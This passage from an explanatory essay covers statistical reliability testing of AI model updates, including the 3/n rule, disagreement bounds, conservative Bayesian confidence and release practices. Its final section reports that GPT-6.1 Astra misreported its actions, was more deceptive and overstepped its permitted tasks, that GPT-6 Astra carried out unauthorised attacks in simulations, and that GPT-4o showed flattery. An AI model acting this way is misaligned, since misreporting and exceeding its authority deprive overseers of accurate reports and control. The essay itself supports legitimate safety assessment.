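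Claims of high reliability also need very long tests. To show that a system fails at most once in a million demands, testers need three million demands without a failure. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends this kind of testing but states that it can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability.

### What the calculation assumes

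The 3/n rule assumes that the demands are independent and match actual use, that the testers recognise every failure, and that the system stays the same throughout.

Many test sets differ from actual use because their designers want to find faults. Zhao calls testing for this purpose debug testing and distinguishes it from acceptance testing, which estimates how often a system will fail in service. Suppose difficult requests make up 1% of real use but half of a test, and a model fails on 4% of them and on 0.02% of the rest. The model fails on about 2% of the test but only 0.06% of real requests. Testers can correct for this by weighting each result by how often that kind of request occurs in use, but weighting can't account for kinds of request that the test left out.

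A model that passes a task in one wording may fail it in another. Zhao cites an experiment in which prompt formats with the same meaning changed a Llama 2 model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, address a similar problem in classifiers by estimating how often they fail on small variations of an input and combining these estimates with the operational profile. This method is harder to apply to text, where changing one word can change the right answer.

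Answers from the same conversation are rarely independent. If testers collect 3,000 answers from 300 conversations, and the answers in each conversation are either all right or all wrong, they have only 300 independent observations, and the limit is 1% instead of 0.1%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, argue that assessors don't need to assume independence.

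Judging errors also weaken the claim. If the judge misses a third of failures, 3,000 apparently clean demands support an upper limit of only 0.15% on the failure rate. If the judge rejects 1% of good answers, about 30 false alarms will hide the few real failures. Zhao suggests that experts check a sample of an automatic judge's decisions, because two automatic judges can agree while sharing the same bias.

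Some systems change too often for a long test. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes continuous updating, in which new data regularly flow back into a model's training. If the weights change after every 500 demands, no version's own record can support an upper limit on the failure rate below 0.6%.

### A bound from disagreements

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, explain that IEC 61508 accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions. They consider this too strict because small changes rarely reduce reliability radically. The old record therefore remains relevant to the changed system, but it is hard to say how relevant.

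A simple bound, derived here and not taken from the literature, gives one answer. Give both versions the same demand x. If their outputs are the same, the new version fails only if the old one does. If their outputs differ, the new version may fail whatever the old one did. Therefore

F_new(x) ≤ F_old(x) + D(x)

where F is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and D(x) is 1 if the outputs differ and 0 if they match. Multiplying by the frequency of each demand and adding up gives

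p_new ≤ p_old + d

where d is the share of demands on which the versions disagree. If the old version's limit is 0.1% and the versions disagree on 2% of demands, the new version's limit is 2.1%. The update has made the guarantee 21 times weaker, at least until somebody examines the disagreements.

The bound is pessimistic because it treats every disagreement as a new failure. The exact relation is

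p_new = p_old + b − r

where b is the share of all demands that the update breaks (the negative flips) and r is the share that it repairs. In one special case, b is zero by design. Salako and colleagues describe adding an independent safety monitor to a system, so that the new system fails only on demands where the old one also failed. An update to a model's weights offers no such guarantee.

The bound is still useful because the developer can count disagreements without knowing the right answers. In the example, the developer could run both versions on 3,000 fresh requests and have people judge only the 60 or so where they differ. If the new version is right on all of those, b is at most 0.1%, and the new limit is 0.2%. This limit holds with at least 90% confidence, because each of the two figures behind it has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. Testing the new version directly would take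 more than 1,000 judged answers to reach the same result.

Judging only the changed answers saves less work as updates get larger. Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, Cacioli found a reliable change on 28% of the questions, and a developer would have to judge those answers. Unexamined disagreements also add up across updates, so ten updates with 2% each raise the limit from 0.1% to 20.1%. Comparing the latest version directly with the last fully tested one can give a much lower figure, since some later answers may match the original again.

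The bound also assumes that people use both versions in the same way. If an update improves a programming tool and its users give it harder jobs as a result, the old version's record is weak evidence of how well the new version will do those jobs.

### Deciding whether two answers differ

Some outputs are easy to compare. Sheng and Lu graded multiple-choice questions by the chosen option and most mathematics problems by the final answer. They ran generated programs against automatic tests with a five-second time limit. Two programs with different code can both pass, so a developer would compare their test results instead of their code.

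Free text has no equally simple rule. Two long answers almost never match word for word, so a literal comparison would put d close to 100% and be useless to the developer. Measuring how similar the wording is doesn't solve the problem either. "You have 30 days to return it" and "You have 14 days to return it" are nearly identical, but at most one of them is right, and two answers with no words in common can mean the same thing.

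The developer therefore has to check whether two answers would receive the same verdict, and some of these checks will be wrong. If they miss a new failure on 0.5% of demands, the developer must add 0.5 percentage points to the bound. Random sampling doesn't invalidate the bound, but it can make d large even without an update.

A disagreement also doesn't show which version is right. Hatherley imagines a doctor who sees two patients with the same symptoms and history, one before an update and one after, and the model gives them different diagnoses. The second diagnosis isn't more likely to be correct just because the model is newer. Two hospitals can also get different diagnoses for such patients on the same day if each updates its own copy of the model with local data. One hospital's tests then no longer cover the other's model.

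### Confidence that a replacement is no worse

A developer usually has some reason to think that a new version is better. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated how much this belief can support confidence in the new version's reliability. They let c be an assessor's confidence that the new system's failure probability is no higher than the old one's. They then looked for the worst result consistent with everything the assessor believes, an approach they call conservative Bayesian inference.

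If the assessor knows the old failure probability exactly, the expected probability for the new system, before any tests of it, is at most

c · p_old + (1 − c) · 1

If c is 90% and the old version's failure probability is 0.1%, this is about 10%. Nearly all of it comes from the remaining 10% of doubt, because in that case the new version could fail every time.

A few tests make such a disastrous system unlikely. The table gives the worst-case expected failure probability for an assessor who is 99% sure that the old system fails on at most 0.1% of demands and 90% sure that the new one is no worse.

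| Failure-free tests of the new system | Worst-case expected failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% |
| 10 | 0.51% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% |

The figure for the failure rate never falls below 0.1%, however many tests the new system passes. The assessor has said only that the old system probably fails no more than 0.1% of the time and that the new one is probably no worse, so in the worst case both fail at exactly that rate.

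Littlewood and colleagues can get below this floor if the assessor also believes that the old system may have no faults. If the assessor gives this a probability of 50%, the figure after 10,000 clean tests falls to 0.0037%. That belief might be reasonable for a small program that shuts down a reactor, but it is hardly reasonable for a language model with known errors.

They also warn that even if an assessor is certain the new system is no worse than the old one, using the old system's estimates as a seemingly cautious starting point and updating them with new tests gives a result that is too optimistic. Suppose the old system is equally likely to be perfect or to fail on 1% of demands. If the assessor assumes the same for the new system, 300 clean tests make the 1% rate very unlikely and lower the expected failure probability to 0.047%. But the new system would also be no worse if it failed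 on a third of a per cent of demands in the case where the old one fails on 1%. A system with that lower rate is much more likely to pass 300 tests, so passing them is weaker evidence against it. The expected failure probability is then 0.090%, almost twice as high.

The method's main weakness is the choice of c. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no assessor who had put a number on it, and they chose the figures in their examples arbitrarily. They suggest 50% as a cautious value for bug fixes. For a model, c should depend on the requirement. Sheng and Lu made 30 comparisons between successive releases and found that accuracy rose in 29, which supports a high c for accuracy on such tests. But in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, fine-tuning on harmless data made Llama 3 more likely to answer harmful requests in all six orders of training, so a high c for refusals would have been wrong.

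### Claims tied to a version, its users and its conditions

Zhao argues that a reliability claim should name the version, the users and the conditions it covers. In a worked example, a company wants to use a chatbot for billing disputes. It will accept a version only if the 95% upper limit on the probability of a serious failure in a conversation is below 2.5%. Serious failures include giving materially wrong advice, disclosing private account details and falsely reporting that a dispute has been resolved.

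The tests in the example give an estimated failure probability of 1.8%, with an upper limit of 2.9%. The company rejects the version because this evidence is too weak to show that the true probability is below 2.5%, although it may be. Twelve failures in 667 conversations would produce these figures, assuming independent conversations and perfect judging. With the same share of failures, the company would need about 1,500 conversations to bring the upper limit below 2.5%.

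The company also records everything the result depends on, including the weights and the other parts of the service. It gives the judge and its instructions their own version numbers, since a stricter judge can make an unchanged model seem worse. The record includes a review date and a list of changes that require an earlier reassessment. Zhao suggests light monitoring between full tests, with a new full test after a major change rather than after every release.

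Zhao presents this as a research programme and says nobody has validated the complete method. The method also covers only ordinary use. An attacker can look for the rare inputs on which a model fails, so a low average failure rate doesn't show that the model is secure. Agents need further tests, because an agent can do something unacceptable on the way to a correct final answer.

### What release practices can detect

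Many developers test every new version on a fixed collection of demands, called a regression set. If an update breaks 0.1% of demands, a set of 1,000 chosen at random has a 63% chance of including at least one broken demand. If the broken demands all concern a subject missing from the set, the chance is zero. A regression set also loses value as a random sample if developers keep adjusting an update until it passes, so they then need fresh demands to use the 3/n rule.

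In a gradual release, the developer first gives the new version to a small share of users. This can reveal failures that no tester thought of, but only if somebody notices them. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and sends 1% of them to a new version that fails on 0.2% of requests, while the old version fails on 0.1%. The new version causes about 20 failures a day instead of 10. If users report one failure in 20, the developer receives an average of one report a day instead of one every two days, and chance could easily hide that difference for a week. Gradual release is even less useful for catching faults that users enjoy. For example, users gave favourable ratings to a flattering version of GPT-4o when OpenAI tried it out.

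A developer can also keep the old version available and send it the requests on which the new one seems most likely to fail. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of requests. In one Gemma update, choosing the requests with a signal that compares the two versions caught 29.4% of the negative flips on a programming test, while choosing them by the new version's confidence caught none. The net gain was 1.8 percentage points, or about three of the 164 problems. The other two cases they highlighted showed no clear gain, because the old version also got some requests wrong that the new one would have got right. They chose the signals after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose in advance might do worse.

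Version pinning lets a customer stay on a particular version when the provider releases a new one. This keeps the customer's own test results relevant for longer, though it doesn't detect problems. The customer still depends on the provider to keep the prompt, filters and other settings unchanged. A pinned model also lacks information about events after its training, and the provider may eventually withdraw it.

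Rolling back to the old version limits the damage after somebody has found a problem. The number of extra failures is roughly the increase in the failure rate multiplied by the number of requests the new version handles before the old one is restored, so slow detection can cause more failures than slow restoration. Old test results apply again only if the developer restores the whole configuration and people still use the service in the same way. Restoring the weights also would not remove any notes that the withdrawn version wrote to an agent's memory.

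### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

Regulators also have to decide how much new evidence a change requires. Littlewood and colleagues mention two rules that compare a new system with an old one. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer must show that a new medical device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. French railway law requires that a changed system be at least as safe as it was before.

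The FDA also accepts a predetermined change control plan for software that its manufacturer expects to keep changing. In it, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, a manufacturer that follows it can make those changes without a new application. A significant change outside the plan still needs a separate review.

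Under such a plan, the manufacturer commits to the tests and the pass mark before seeing how the new version performs, so it can't choose them to suit the result. The new version has to pass these tests itself, because the old version's results don't carry over. But the tests cover only the harms that somebody foresaw. A plan to retrain a diagnostic model on newer scans might require a minimum overall accuracy but no separate results for each group of patients, and a decline in one group could then go undetected.

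### The GPT-6.1 Astra release

Tests before release can stop a version from being released. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in ChatGPT and Codex in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in the company's own tests and sometimes did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user.

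Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reported this from the Wall Street Journal's account, which did not name the evaluations. The model had also improved, in that it was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making a model more persistent and keeping it within its authorised limits. None of these reports attributes the problems to repeated training.

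OpenAI's tests detected the faults before the public could use the model. In 2025, by contrast, the company had no release test for the flattery that led it to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. Outsiders don't have the scores or the number of trials, so they can't calculate a failure rate or tell how large the decline was.

A comparison with the previous version also depends on how good that version was. The predecessor in this case was presumably GPT-6 Astra. Mint reports that in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers. If a company accepts any version that fails at most 10% more often than the last, the failure rate can rise 2.6-fold over ten releases. A release check therefore also needs a fixed limit, such as the 2.5% in Zhao's example.
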